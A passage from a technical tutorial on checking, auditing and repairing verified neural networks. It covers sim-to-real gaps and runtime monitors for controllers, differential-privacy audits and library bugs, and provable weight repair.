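| 3.2 | 0.24 / 0.24 | 0.76 / 5.00 | 13° left | 6° right |
| 3.3 | 0.24 / 0.24 | 0.70 / 5.00 | 13° left | 10° right |

The motion agrees with the model throughout, but the ray fails at 3.1 seconds. The last column shows that with a correct scan, the network would have steered away from the wall at 3.2 and 3.3 seconds, so it isn't at fault in the sense of the proof.

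If every deviation counts, though, the log contradicts the model at the first step, because the ray returned 0.81 metres instead of 0.80. No real car follows equations exactly, so the investigator needs a tolerance, and can reasonably base it on the deviations in runs that ended safely. A one-centimetre error that is common in safe runs probably doesn't explain a crash, but an error of more than four metres might.

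The position in the log should come from something other than the suspect sensor, such as a ceiling camera. If software estimates the position from the LiDAR scans, a wall missing from the scans can shift the estimate, so that the car seems to jump sideways in the log. The investigator would then blame the motion model instead of the LiDAR.

Two further simulations make step 5 more convincing. One removes the same number of rays somewhere harmless, to check that the crash depends on which rays are missing. The other starts from the full recorded fault pattern and restores the suspect rays, to check that the crash disappears. If adding the first deviation doesn't reproduce the failure, the investigator should try the next one in the log.

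### Measuring the gap and adding it to the model

If the real environment deviates slightly from the proof's model at every step, the proof does not cover it, because the model allows no deviation. One response is to measure the deviations and verify a model that allows for deviations of that size.

Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, put a robot in a random state, gave it a random command and measured the distance between the state it reached and the state the model predicted. They repeated this N times and took the largest error, Λ, as the gap. The new model is the old one plus a disturbance:

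next state = f(state, command) + d, where the size of d is at most Λ

The errors can follow any distribution, as long as the N samples are independent. Then, with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ, the next error drawn in the same way has a probability of at least 1 − ε of being no larger than the gap Λ. For small wheeled robots in a laboratory, 600 samples gave a gap of 0.198. With ε set to 0.005, we can be 95% confident that at least 99.5% of such errors are within that gap.

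This guarantee covers one step, but a run in these experiments could last 200 steps. If each step had an independent 0.5% chance of exceeding the gap, only about 37% of runs would stay within it throughout. By the simplest calculation, we would need about 60,000 samples to be 95% confident that at least 99% of runs stay within the gap. The guarantee also applies only to states and commands drawn the same way as the samples, and a controller may often steer the system into states that the sampling rarely reached.

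The gap is large in this case. The fastest robot in the model moves 0.0066 metres and turns about 0.1 radians in one step, so the disturbance can be nearly twice as large as the modelled movement. If the disturbances all pushed in one direction, they could move a robot across its 3.2-metre arena in 17 steps, and no worst-case proof of collision avoidance could succeed. Akella and colleagues avoid this by drawing the disturbances at random, so that the disturbances largely cancel out. If the controller then succeeds in all 300 randomly chosen simulations, the researchers can be 95% confident that it succeeds in at least 99% of such scenarios, but only for disturbances that behave like the random ones.

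In the real tests, the wheeled robots succeeded in all 40 runs and a four-legged robot in all 10. Those runs alone give 95% confidence only that the failure rates are below about 7% and 26%, respectively.

In the heater example, the worst-case proof covers fewer steps when it allows for larger errors. With a gap of 0.01, the reading can rise by 0.06 per step, and the proof covers eight steps instead of ten. Allowing for the 0.23 jump in the earlier log would require a gap of 0.18, and the proof would cover two steps. Similarly, allowing for errors of more than four metres on every LiDAR ray would account for the missing walls but make the reachable sets useless. A bounded disturbance therefore suits small, continual errors better than rare, large ones.

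Two later papers that cite this work, *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (2025) and *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026), describe the gap with a function instead of a single number. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) instead train a controller in simulation while gradually enlarging the region of operation in which statistical tests find it safe. They report that the size of this region indicates, before deployment, how good the controller is.

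### Checking the assumptions while the system runs

The other response leaves the model unchanged and checks during use whether it still applies. The simplest version checks whether inputs meet the proof's precondition. In *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) propose writing each component's proof as a contract that states what the component assumes and what it guarantees. A guard detects inputs outside the assumptions and triggers a fail-safe action. For the heater, the guard would switch the power off at any reading above 1.

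The ModelPlex method (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) also checks how the state changes. It derives a formula from the verified model, and two successive states satisfy that formula only if the model allows the step between them. For the heater, the formula is the limit of 0.05 per step, so the monitor would have raised the alarm at the jump in the earlier log, while the reading was still below 1.

*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) contrasts ModelPlex monitors with the older Simplex design. Both override a controller when its commands become unsafe, but ModelPlex monitors also check the physical behaviour, and a computer-checked proof connects them to the model.

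As long as every step passes, the real system has done only what the model allows, so the safety proof applies to it. The proof doesn't cover what happens after a failed check. If the reading had jumped straight from 0.58 to 1.1, the alarm would have come too late. The monitor also depends on measurements, and a faulty sensor can cause errors in both the monitor and the controller. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose state the monitor can't measure exactly. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) carried the proofs through to the executable program and tried the program on robot hardware. The main remaining assumption is the physical model, which verified monitors check during use.

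Some assumptions don't have a yes-or-no test. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, build monitors that estimate the probability that an assumption holds, and combine the estimates. They consider assumptions about the starting state, the motion and the sensors. If a proof needs two independent assumptions, and the monitors' estimates are 0.9 and 0.8, the probability that both hold is the product, 0.72. The average, 0.85, is too high, and the error grows when the estimates are further apart. With 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.5 but the product is 0.09.

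The proof guarantees safety whenever its assumptions hold, so the probability of safety is at least as high as the probability that they hold. If the combined monitor overstates the probability that the assumptions hold by at most some amount, it overstates the probability of safety by no more than that amount. Ruchkin and colleagues also bound the error in both directions, but this requires the system to be mostly unsafe when the assumptions fail. Otherwise the monitor raises alarms about runs that end safely. Their bounds for combining monitors cover only two assumptions, which must be independent given the combined confidence. A shared cause, such as a power fault that affects both the sensor and the motor, could break that condition.

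They tested the method in two simulations. One was a car climbing a hill that was sometimes steeper than the proof assumed. The other was an underwater vehicle following a pipeline, with a one-in-three chance of a stuck fin. This table shows how often each monitor gave a random safe moment a higher score than a random unsafe one, where 50% is guessing:

| Monitor | Hill car | Underwater vehicle |
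|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 70% | 80% |
| Second monitor alone | 67% | 66% |
| Product of the two | 78% | 82% |

Combining the monitors helped in both cases, but only slightly for the underwater vehicle. In the worst range of scores, the product overstated the chance of safety by about 18 percentage points in both simulations. Tuning the monitors to be more cautious removed this overconfidence for the underwater vehicle but hardly changed it for the hill car, where scores above 90% remained too high. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore suggest using such a monitor for early warning and not for the final decision about safety.

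Newer work does part of the proof while the system is running. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) starts from a neural certificate, a second network whose values are supposed to show that the controlled system stays safe. Proving this over the whole state space can take too long, so a monitor repeatedly proves it for a short period ahead, without needing access to the controller. In a simulated satellite rendezvous, the monitor detected violations of the certificate and kept the system safe with little extra computation. The guarantee covers only the short period ahead, so the satellite needs a safe response that it can complete in the time left.

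*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes using large AI models to translate requirements, contracts and counterexamples into candidate monitoring rules. The paper sets out a research agenda and does not present a tested system. A badly translated rule, like a badly written property, could check something other than what the proof assumes.

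## When the guarantee is statistical: auditing a privacy proof

One confirmed counterexample refutes a property that covers every input. But some proofs only limit how likely an outcome is, and no single run can contradict them. The main example in machine learning is differential privacy, which limits how much any one training example can affect the trained network. Without such a limit, an attacker may be able to use the network to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, and in the worst case to recover the record itself.

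Differential privacy is a property of the training procedure, not of any one network it produces. To test it, in what researchers call a privacy audit, an investigator usually has to train many networks and compare how often a given outcome occurs.

### A limit that an attack can test

Training involves random choices, so repeating it on the same data gives a different network each time. Let D and D′ be two sets of training data that differ in one example. A training procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible networks,

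Pr[training on D gives a network in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[training on D′ gives a network in S] + δ

This ε is unrelated to the ε that limits changes to an image. If ε and δ are both 0, the extra example has no effect. As ε grows, the guarantee weakens quickly, because e^ε is about 1.23 for an ε of 0.21, 2.7 for 1 and nearly 3,000 for 8. δ, often 10⁻⁵, is a small allowance for rare outcomes that break the limit.

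To get something testable, suppose an attacker looks at a network and guesses whether its training data included a certain example. Let S be the set of networks for which the attacker guesses "yes". If D contains the example and D′ doesn't, the probability on the left is the true positive rate (TPR) and the one on the right is the false positive rate (FPR). Rearranging gives

(TPR − δ)/FPR ≤ e^ε

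With an ε of 0.21 and a δ of 10⁻⁵, an attack that wrongly guesses "yes" 1% of the time can correctly guess "yes" at most 1.235% of the time. The guarantee sets this limit for every possible attack, so an auditor can refute it by finding one attack that exceeds the limit.

The auditor also has to rule out luck. Suppose an attack guesses "yes" for one of 1,000 networks trained with the example and for none of 1,000 trained without it. The measured ratio is infinite, but it comes from a single guess. Auditors therefore use Clopper-Pearson confidence limits, which give the lowest TPR and highest FPR reasonably compatible with the counts. Here, at 99% confidence, the TPR could be as low as 0.0005% and the FPR as high as 0.5%, so the result is no evidence against the claim.

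### How private training works

Most private training uses an algorithm called DP-SGD. Ordinary training computes a gradient for each example, which is a list of numbers showing how to change the weights to reduce the error on that example. It then adjusts the weights using the average gradient of a batch. DP-SGD first shortens any gradient longer than a fixed limit, which is called clipping, and then adds random noise to the average.

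The sensitivity is the most that one example can change the batch's gradient. The noise must be proportional to the sensitivity, so if a programmer calculates a sensitivity ten times too small, the noise will also be ten times too small.

### An audit from start to finish

In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr and colleagues audited Backpropagation Clipping, a variant of DP-SGD with a proof and public code. The method trained a network to recognise MNIST digits with 98.9% accuracy at a claimed ε of 0.21 and δ of 10⁻⁵. This was a 30-fold improvement on the previous best result, which might itself have made a reader suspicious.

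The auditors added one image to the standard training set of 60,000. The image was a digit with the wrong label and a small checkerboard pattern in one corner. A network trained on this image tends to have a lower loss (a smaller error) on it than one trained without it. The auditors used only the finished network, and guessed that the image had been in the training set if the loss was below 2.64.

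| | Trained with the image | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Attack guesses "yes" | 4,922 (true positives) | 174 (false positives) |
| Confidence limit per 100,000 | At least 4,491 | At most 274 |

If the claim had been true, a false positive rate of 174 in 100,000 would have allowed a true positive rate of only about 216 in 100,000. Using the confidence limits instead of the raw counts, the calculation is

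(0.04491 − 0.00001)/0.00274 ≈ 16.4

The natural logarithm of 16.4 is about 2.797, so ε is above 2.79, more than ten times the claimed value. The probability that limits would be this far wrong by chance is less than one in ten billion.

The auditors chose the attack's image and its threshold of 2.64 by experiment. They tried 25 test images, training 1,000 networks with each and 1,000 with none, and kept the image that gave the highest estimate of ε. They then trained 2,000 more networks to find the best threshold. They discarded all of these networks and trained new ones for the final count.

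They needed new networks because the best of many attempts is usually partly lucky. Suppose the training had been perfectly private, and each of the 25 images had a 1% chance of appearing to refute the claim. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one false refutation would be 22%. Testing the best image on new networks brings that chance back to 1%.

The audit trained many more networks than it needed to refute the claim. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that 1,000 networks, or about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject an ε of 0.21 with 99% confidence. A rough calculation supports this. With 500 networks of each kind, the same rates would give about 25 true positives and one false positive. The lower confidence limit on the true positives would be about 14 and the upper limit on the false positives about 7.4. Their ratio of 1.9 is well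 above the 1.23 that the claim allows. The extra networks allowed the auditors to show that ε was at least ten times too low and, by their own account, to produce a nicer graph.

### One division too many

The audit showed that the program broke its guarantee but didn't show why. Tramèr and colleagues found the cause by reading the code, which divided the sensitivity by the batch size one extra time.

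A batch of four examples with a clipping limit of 1 shows how this can happen. If the program clips each gradient and then takes the average, one example can change the result by at most 1/4. If it divides each gradient by four before clipping, a gradient of length 4 is reduced to length 1, so clipping leaves it unchanged. The sensitivity is then 1 instead of 1/4. Backpropagation Clipping worked in the second way, because its loss function had already divided by the batch size, but the code calculated the noise as if it worked in the first way.

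The audited network used batches of 4,096, so the noise was 4,096 times too small. In the worst case, an error that large would allow an ε far above 2.79. The audit's figure is a lower bound from one particular attack, and a better attack might have raised it.

A check that takes much less computation would have exposed the mistake. Each example contributes at most the sensitivity to a batch's gradient, so that gradient can't be longer than the batch size times the sensitivity. In the small example, the code would use a sensitivity of 1/4, which implies a limit of 4 × 1/4 = 1. But four examples whose gradients point in the same direction can produce a batch gradient of length 4. For the real settings, the code's sensitivity implied a limit of 0.01 in each layer, while the correct limit is about 41. Tramèr and colleagues report that the original code fails this check and that the corrected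 sensitivity passes it. The check needs only one batch, although a batch with small gradients could pass even if the code were wrong.

The developers accepted the finding and began increasing the noise to match the theory. The added noise significantly reduces accuracy, but Tramèr and colleagues do not report by how much. The original combination of 98.9% accuracy and an ε of 0.21 therefore depended on the bug.

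### Shuffled data and a proof about random sampling

Code with correct arithmetic can also break a privacy guarantee if it departs from an assumption of the proof. The usual proof for DP-SGD assumes Poisson sampling, in which every example has the same small chance of being included in each batch, independently of the others. Many programs instead shuffle the data and cut it into batches of equal size. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) describes these as the two standard methods.

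With 10,000 examples and batches of 100, Poisson sampling gives each example a 1% chance of joining any one batch. Over 100 batches, a particular example has a 37% chance of never taking part. With shuffling, every example takes part exactly once in each pass through the data. An attacker who knows this is less uncertain, and the Poisson proof can use so little noise partly because of that uncertainty.

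Engineers shuffle because it is faster than Poisson sampling, which needs random access to the whole dataset and produces batches of varying size that modern hardware handles poorly. Nobody has a tight proof for shuffling, so developers have often reported the ε for Poisson sampling instead. In *Scalable DP-SGD*, Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024) derived lower bounds on ε for a simplified form of shuffled training and found they can be substantially higher than the Poisson values. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) still describes shuffling as the choice of many large-scale implementations.

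Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, tested 101 combinations of settings from two published papers, one on image classifiers and one on language models. They found a substantial gap in about two-thirds of them. This table gives the largest gap for each dataset:

| Dataset | Reported ε | ε from the audit, at least | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 6.24 | 6.39 | 1.02 |
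| Places-365 (images) | 7.53 | 13.54 | 1.80 |
| SST-2 (text) | 3.00 | 9.80 | 3.27 |
| QNLI (text) | 3.00 | 10.60 | 3.53 |
| Persona-Chat (text) | 2.99 | 11.08 | 3.70 |
| MNLI (text) | 3.00 | 12.73 | 4.25 |

Annamalai and colleagues simulated only the noisy sums, ten million times for each setting, and let the attacker choose every gradient, so these figures don't measure leaks from the published networks. Such an attacker is unrealistic, but the proof is meant to cover even that attacker, so the results refute the reported guarantees. The researchers also chose the best threshold on the same simulations they used for the estimate. The resulting bias is probably small with so many simulations, but this method is less strict than that of Tramèr and colleagues, who used fresh networks.

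They then audited real training runs with three kinds of attacker. The weakest chose only the gradient of the target example, and its estimates of ε were all below the claimed value. A stronger attacker also chose one gradient in each of the other batches, pointing in the opposite direction. For a small image classifier with a claimed ε of 1 and batches of 100, this attacker raised the estimate to 3.46. The strongest attacker, who chose every gradient, raised it only to about 4.

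The extra gradients help because they give the attacker more to compare. Suppose there are four batches and the attacker measures how far each one moves in the target's direction. Ignoring noise, the weakest attacker has to tell 0, 0, 1, 0 from 0, 0, 0, 0, which differ in one place. The stronger attacker has to tell −1, −1, 1, −1 from a sequence such as −1, 0, −1, −1, which differs in two places because a blank example has replaced the target and landed in another batch.

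A smaller mistake can do more damage than the choice of shuffling. Some programs reverse two commands, grouping the data into batches before shuffling the batches, so the same examples always stay together. Annamalai and colleagues searched public code for ordinary, non-private training and found this order in 290 files, compared with about 10,800 that shuffled first. When they audited it in private training with a claimed ε of 0.1, their estimate of ε rose from 0.09 to 1.00.

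### Looking inside privacy libraries

All these audits count the outputs of training, so they need many runs and don't locate the fault. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, use a "grey-box" method that also examines values inside the program. It relies on the principle that private data should influence a program only through a few components that add noise or make random selections.

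The method runs the program twice. In the first run, on D, it records the inputs and outputs of each of these components and the state of the random number generator. In the second run, on D′, it records the new inputs but makes each component return its old output. Everything outside the components should be identical in the two runs. If the program takes a different branch, or a value that should be public has changed, private data has leaked without noise being added to it. The method also checks that the two inputs to each component don't differ by more than the declared sensitivity.

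Suppose a program counts the records, doubles the count and adds noise calibrated to a sensitivity of 1. With three records in D and four in D′, the inputs to the noise component are 6 and 8, which differ by 2, so the declared sensitivity is wrong. Two quick runs are enough to find this error and the step that caused it. If developers don't trust a component, they can run it many times on its two recorded inputs and estimate its ε separately, which takes much less computation than repeating the whole program.

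Cebere and colleagues applied the method to 12 open-source libraries and found faults in eight. Seven of the eight had faults that weaken privacy:

| Library | Example of a fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| SmartNoise SDK | Clips the data but then uses the unclipped original | One extreme record can have an unlimited effect |
| Synthcity | The formula for the noise contains a factor that can be zero | The program may add no noise |
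| Diffprivlib | Calculates a sensitivity from a feature's lower limit and ignores the upper one | Too little noise, or none |
| Private-PGM | Declares a sensitivity of 2 where the correct value is 4 | A selection step can use twice the declared ε |
| MOSTLY AI | Runs two noisy steps but records the cost of one | The true ε can be twice the reported value |
| dpmm | Takes the range of possible values from the private data | One extreme record can change the range |
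| Opacus | Scales its updates by the exact number of training examples | The updates can reveal that number |

The Private-PGM fault seems to have appeared when developers moved the algorithm into the library, because the original research code has the correct value. The eighth library, SmartNoise SQL, omitted a logarithm, which made its estimate of the privacy loss too high, so it lost accuracy unnecessarily but leaked nothing. Cebere and colleagues report 13 privacy violations, but their results table shows 12 faults, including the one in SmartNoise SQL. They stopped at the first bug in each implementation, so there may well be more.

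Whether the Opacus fault counts as a violation depends on the definition of D and D′. If one has an extra record, the number of records is private. If they differ because one record has been replaced, both have the same number of records, so the program can treat that number as public. An auditor has to use the same definition as the proof, or the audit tests a different claim.

### Faults that audits miss

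The three attackers in the shuffling experiments show that an audit can pass a faulty program because its attack is too weak. The audit's statistics matter too. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) compares a new auditing method with three older ones on versions of DP-SGD with deliberately inserted bugs. In the new method, the auditor observes every step of training and uses the fact that the noise should follow a normal distribution. The auditor can then estimate the probability of rare outcomes from common ones, much as one can estimate how many people are over two metres tall from the average height and the spread. This cuts the number of training runs needed from thousands to two.

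| Fault | Found by | Missed by |
|---|---|---|
| Only 100 possible noise patterns | Nasr and colleagues' method and one older method | The two other older methods |
| Noise slightly too small (claimed ε 1.27, true ε 1.57) | Nasr and colleagues' method | All three older methods, even at a true ε of 2.17 |
| Shuffling instead of Poisson sampling, in batches of 100 | An attacker who chooses a gradient in every batch | An attacker who chooses only the target's gradient |
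| The same fault in an image classifier with a claimed ε of 1 | An audit with 10,000 networks | An audit with 1,000 networks |
| Shuffling after batching | An attacker who chooses every gradient | Both weaker attackers |

The first fault is plausible, since an official example for JAX, a machine learning framework, once reused a random seed when adding noise to different sets of weights.

Nasr and colleagues test the noise by inserting the chosen gradient at every step, so their audit never runs the code that selects examples for each batch. They warn that it would probably miss a bug in the sampling. Audits that need only one training run insert many test examples at once and guess which ones the training used. According to Xiang, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission*, the first rigorous method of this kind generally underestimates ε, even for the simplest use of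 normally distributed noise.

Grey-box audits can miss a bug that appears only for data nobody tried, or only once in 10,000 runs. Developers have to mark by hand which values should stay the same. Because the second run repeats the random choices of the first, both runs would shuffle in the same way, and a program that shuffles would probably pass. Cebere and colleagues call their method "sound but not complete", applying the terms to bugs rather than proofs: every fault it reports is a real mistake in the code, but it can overlook others. Even a real mistake may not affect the output, as when a program computes something from private data and never uses the result.

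### Passing and failing

Xiang and colleagues state a theorem that a procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if and only if every attack, on every pair D and D′, stays within the limits on its error rates. A failed statistical audit therefore refutes the privacy claim about the program, at the stated level of confidence, provided the attacker had only the powers the proof allows. As with the heater, the privacy theorem about the algorithm may still be true. A passed audit is weaker evidence, because it covers one attack on one pair and leaves infinitely many others untested.

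An audit can pass a program whose privacy claim is false. Nasr and colleagues audited training with an ε of 8. An attacker who saw just the finished image classifiers could establish only that ε was at least about 1.6, so this audit would have passed the same program if its developer had claimed an ε of 2, a quarter of the true value. An attacker who observed every step and inserted gradients showed that ε was at least about 7.1, which would easily have exposed the false claim.

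A passed audit is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how large a violation it could have detected. The auditor can measure this by deliberately reducing the noise by a known amount and repeating the audit. If the audit still passes a program with a claimed ε of 2 and a true ε of 8, the earlier pass was very weak evidence for the claimed guarantee.

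## What to do once the cause is known

Once investigators know the cause, they have to decide which other guarantees to withdraw, how to repair the system, and what its makers can claim afterwards. But they usually can't wait until then to decide whether to keep the system running.

### Restricting the system during the investigation

Whether to stop depends on how likely the chain is to be broken, how much harm a failure would do, and what stopping would cost. Suppose that with a broken chain a group of heaters has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a fire each day, a fire costs $1 million, and switching the heaters off costs $500 a day. If P is the probability that the chain is broken, the expected cost of running the heaters is $1,000 × P a day, so switching them off is cheaper once P exceeds 50%.

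In the earlier worked example, P was 15% before any report and 84% after one unchecked report. One report therefore justifies switching the heaters off before anyone replays the failure. With the less reliable test harness, P was only 35% after a report, so it would make sense to keep the heaters on during the replay. If a fire cost $10 million, the threshold would fall to 5%, and the heaters shouldn't have been running even before the report.

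A partial restriction is sometimes better than a full stop or no restriction. Suppose the failure happened at a high reading, and a guard that switches the heaters off above 0.9 costs $50 a day. The guard prevents 90% of fires if high readings are the problem, and none otherwise. After one report, the expected daily cost with the guard is $134 if high readings are the problem, but $890 if the real cause is an old file that returns 1.8 at every reading. The guard is better than a full stop only if the investigators are more than about 52% sure that high readings are the problem.

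Switching off the system can also cause harm. Turning off an aircraft's collision avoidance removes protection in all the encounters the network would have handled well, so the fair comparison is between the system and whatever would replace it. Investigators should copy the evidence before switching anything off, if they can do so safely.

According to the European Commission's *Article 20* page, the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system, as appropriate, if they have "reason to consider" that it doesn't conform to the Act. They can't wait until they know the cause. This duty applies from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. A false certificate triggers it only if the system no longer meets the Act's requirements without that certificate.

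### How far the damage spreads

The cause determines which other guarantees are in doubt.

| Cause | Now in doubt | Still valid | What to re-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The property is not the requirement | Every safety claim that used this property as evidence, including claims about other networks | The theorem | Rewrite the property, test it on a network built to violate it, and verify every affected network again |
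| The deployed network differs from the verified one | Every property proved for that network, on every device with the same build | The theorems about the verified file | Compare the two versions layer by layer, then deploy the verified version or verify the deployed one. Check other networks that went through the same conversion |
| The verifier is wrong | Every "proved" verdict from the affected versions on networks or properties that use the faulty feature | Counterexamples that someone has replayed | Repeat the proofs with a repaired version and with a verifier that shares little code with it |
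| The environment broke an assumption | Every proof that relies on that assumption, including proofs about other components | Proofs that don't use the assumption | Measure the real behaviour, correct the model, and repeat the closed-loop proofs |

A verifier bug can affect a handful of certificates or nearly all of them. The average-pooling bug in auto_LiRPA affected only networks whose pooling stride differed from the window size, so an engineer could find the suspect certificates by searching the network files. The verifier that kept only the last of several results put far more certificates in doubt, because almost every robustness property with more than two classes has several possible violations. If nobody knows the cause, as with the 2023 version of Marabou, engineers can't safely narrow the search and need to repeat every proof from that version.

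A wrong property may weaken the safety claim more than any other cause, even though it affects the mathematics least. The proof about N still holds, but it isn't evidence about a heater that receives readings up to 2.

### Changing the property, the range or the training

If the heater was meant to handle readings up to 2, the corrected property is that the output is at most 1.5 for every x in [0, 2]. Correcting the property is enough if the network satisfies the new version. N doesn't, since N(1.8) is 1.8, so the team has to change the network or restrict its use.

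Narrowing the operating range requires no change to the network or its proof, but something else has to take over outside that range. Bak and Tran's proof for fast aircraft has a restricted range. A monitor that switches the heater off above 1 enforces such a range. Switching off may be acceptable for a heater, but an aircraft still needs something to control it in flight.

Retraining has less predictable effects. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, note that it can take days or weeks, that the original data may be private or lost, and that it can introduce new faults. Fine-tuning, which continues training on a small set of failing inputs, takes less computation but can make the network forget what it had learned and lose accuracy on other inputs, an effect called drawdown. Repairs outside the network can also reduce accuracy, as correcting the noise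 did for Backpropagation Clipping.

### Editing the weights with a proof

Provable repair changes the weights directly and guarantees that the chosen failing inputs give correct outputs. This is difficult because a weight in a ReLU network affects both the value a unit returns and the point at which the unit switches on or off. For example, changing the constant in N's second unit from 1 to 0.8 lowers the unit's output and also makes the unit switch off at 0.8 instead of 1.

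Sotoudeh and Thakur repair a network by keeping two copies of it. One copy stays fixed and determines which units are on. The other computes the values, and the repair changes only one of its layers. The output then depends linearly on the edits, so linear programming can find the smallest edit that works or show that no edit to that layer will.

For the heater, both units of N are on between 0 and 1, and only the first is on between 1 and 2. If the first unit's weight becomes w, the output is wx + 1 − x on the first piece and wx on the second. Each piece is a straight line, so its highest value is at an end. The output is 1 at x = 0, w at x = 1 and 2w at x = 2. To keep 2w at or below 1.5, the smallest total change to the layer lowers w from 1 to 0.75, which gives:

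N′(x) = ReLU(0.75x) + ReLU(1 − x)

This repair satisfies the corrected property but doesn't make the network a better thermostat. It changes the output on [0, 1], where nothing was wrong. N returned exactly 1 throughout that range, whereas N′ falls from 1 to 0.75. N′ then rises to 1.5 at a reading of 2, so the hottest room gets the most power.

Sotoudeh and Thakur tried the method on an ACAS Xu network that violates property 8, which allows either of two advisories in certain encounters. They repaired ten two-dimensional slices of the five-dimensional input set, then tested the result on 5,466 other counterexamples and 5,466 points that the original network got right.

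| | Provable repair | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Slices guaranteed correct | All 10 | None |
| Other counterexamples still wrong | 290 | 216 |
| Correct points that became wrong | 0 | 650 |
| Time | 21 seconds | Stopped unfinished after 78 minutes |

The provable repair caused far less damage, but its proof covers only the ten slices. The researchers used slices because their method for finding the linear pieces couldn't handle more than two dimensions on a network of this size. The 290 remaining counterexamples show that the repaired network still violates property 8 outside those slices, so its certificate can't list property 8 as proved.

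Provable repair can also cause drawdown, a loss of accuracy on other inputs. When Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired an image classifier on 752 photographs that such networks often misclassify, its accuracy on ordinary images fell by 5.3 percentage points, even with the best choice of layer. Two fine-tuning runs lowered it by 13.4 and 15.4 points.

A verifier may also reject the two-copy network because of its unusual structure. Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, avoid this problem by editing the original network. Their method changes the weights of one layer and the biases of that layer and later ones, and adds conditions that fix which units are on at the points being repaired. These conditions are stricter than necessary, so the method may miss a repair that exists. Nawas, Tao and Thakur, in *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*,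 extend provable repair to vision transformers, also without changing the network's structure.

### Repairing a controller several steps before the failure

In a closed loop, correcting the network's last action may not prevent the failure. A car that is already going too fast will hit the obstacle however hard it brakes, so the repair has to change an earlier decision.

Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, search backwards for that decision. Their controllers divide the possible states into cells and take one action in each. When the verifier finds a cell that may lead to a collision, the program looks for a safer action there. If none exists, it goes back one step and tries again. It then combines the changes into one patch and resumes verification from the earliest step they affect.

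Patching repaired all five cruise controllers tested, and each repaired controller is proved safe with no time limit. In a version of the test where both patching and fine-tuning were given in advance the states that make a crash unavoidable, patching changed about 8% of the cells, while fine-tuning the same controllers until they passed verification changed about 97%.

Another of their controllers had no unsafe runs in 1,000 simulations, but the verifier couldn't prove it safe. A patch to 39 cells fixed that in 42 seconds. Kresse and colleagues can't say whether the patch removed a rare fault or only made up for loose bounds. All their test systems have few dimensions, and they regard scaling up as the main remaining challenge.

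Another patching method, REASSURE, changed little of a ReLU controller's behaviour, although it added 2,350 parameters. But the result couldn't be certified because the verifier didn't support the patched network's structure. Before choosing a repair, a team should check that its verifier supports the repaired network's structure.

If the surroundings have changed permanently, for instance because of a new obstacle, a local repair may be enough. In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) start from a barrier certificate, a function that is at most 0 in every starting state, is positive in every unsafe state, and can't go from 0 or below to positive in one step. They keep the old certificate and controller everywhere except in a box around the obstacle. Inside the box, they repair the certificate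 first and change the controller only if that fails.

The method also requires checking every way the system can cross the edge of the box, because the two certificates might each be valid in their own region but incompatible where the regions meet. It succeeded for all five new obstacles tested, in tens of seconds on average, while retraining from scratch failed in most cases. It reduced the controller's reward by an average of 16.2%.

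### Redoing the proof and keeping the failing case

A proof applies to one function, and any edit to the weights creates another. The certificate for N on [0, 1] doesn't carry over to N′, even though N′ happens to satisfy the same limit there. A provable repair guarantees behaviour only on the inputs chosen for repair, so it can't replace the certificate.

The new proof should also use the numbers that the device will store. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), repair tools search over continuous weights and then round the result. The smallest repair is often exactly at the limit, where rounding can undo it. If the heater's limit were 1.4, the repaired weight would be 0.7. A device that keeps three binary places would round this to 0.75 and return 1.5 at a reading of 2.

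A verifier can sometimes reuse work from the old proof when it checks an edited network. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) reuses the way the old proof split the problem into cases, which helps most when the edit is small. After a large edit, many of the old results no longer apply, according to *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023). *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) also describes proving the property for a whole range of weights. For the heater, any w from 0 to 0.75 keeps the output at or below 1.5 on [0, 2], so one proof would cover every later adjustment within that range. If the old proof came from a faulty verifier, it is safer to start again, because the saved cases might contain the same error.

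The failing case should become a permanent test, which the team runs after every change to the network, the libraries or the hardware. What to keep depends on the cause:

| Cause | What to keep | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong property | The old network, which met the old property but failed in use | The verifier finds a counterexample to the new property |
| Different deployed network | The raw input and the verified network's output | The deployed network gives the same output, within the rounding allowance |
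| Faulty verifier | The network, the property and the counterexample | The verifier no longer reports a proof |
| Broken assumption | The full recording | The new model allows every recorded step, or the monitor raises the alarm in time |

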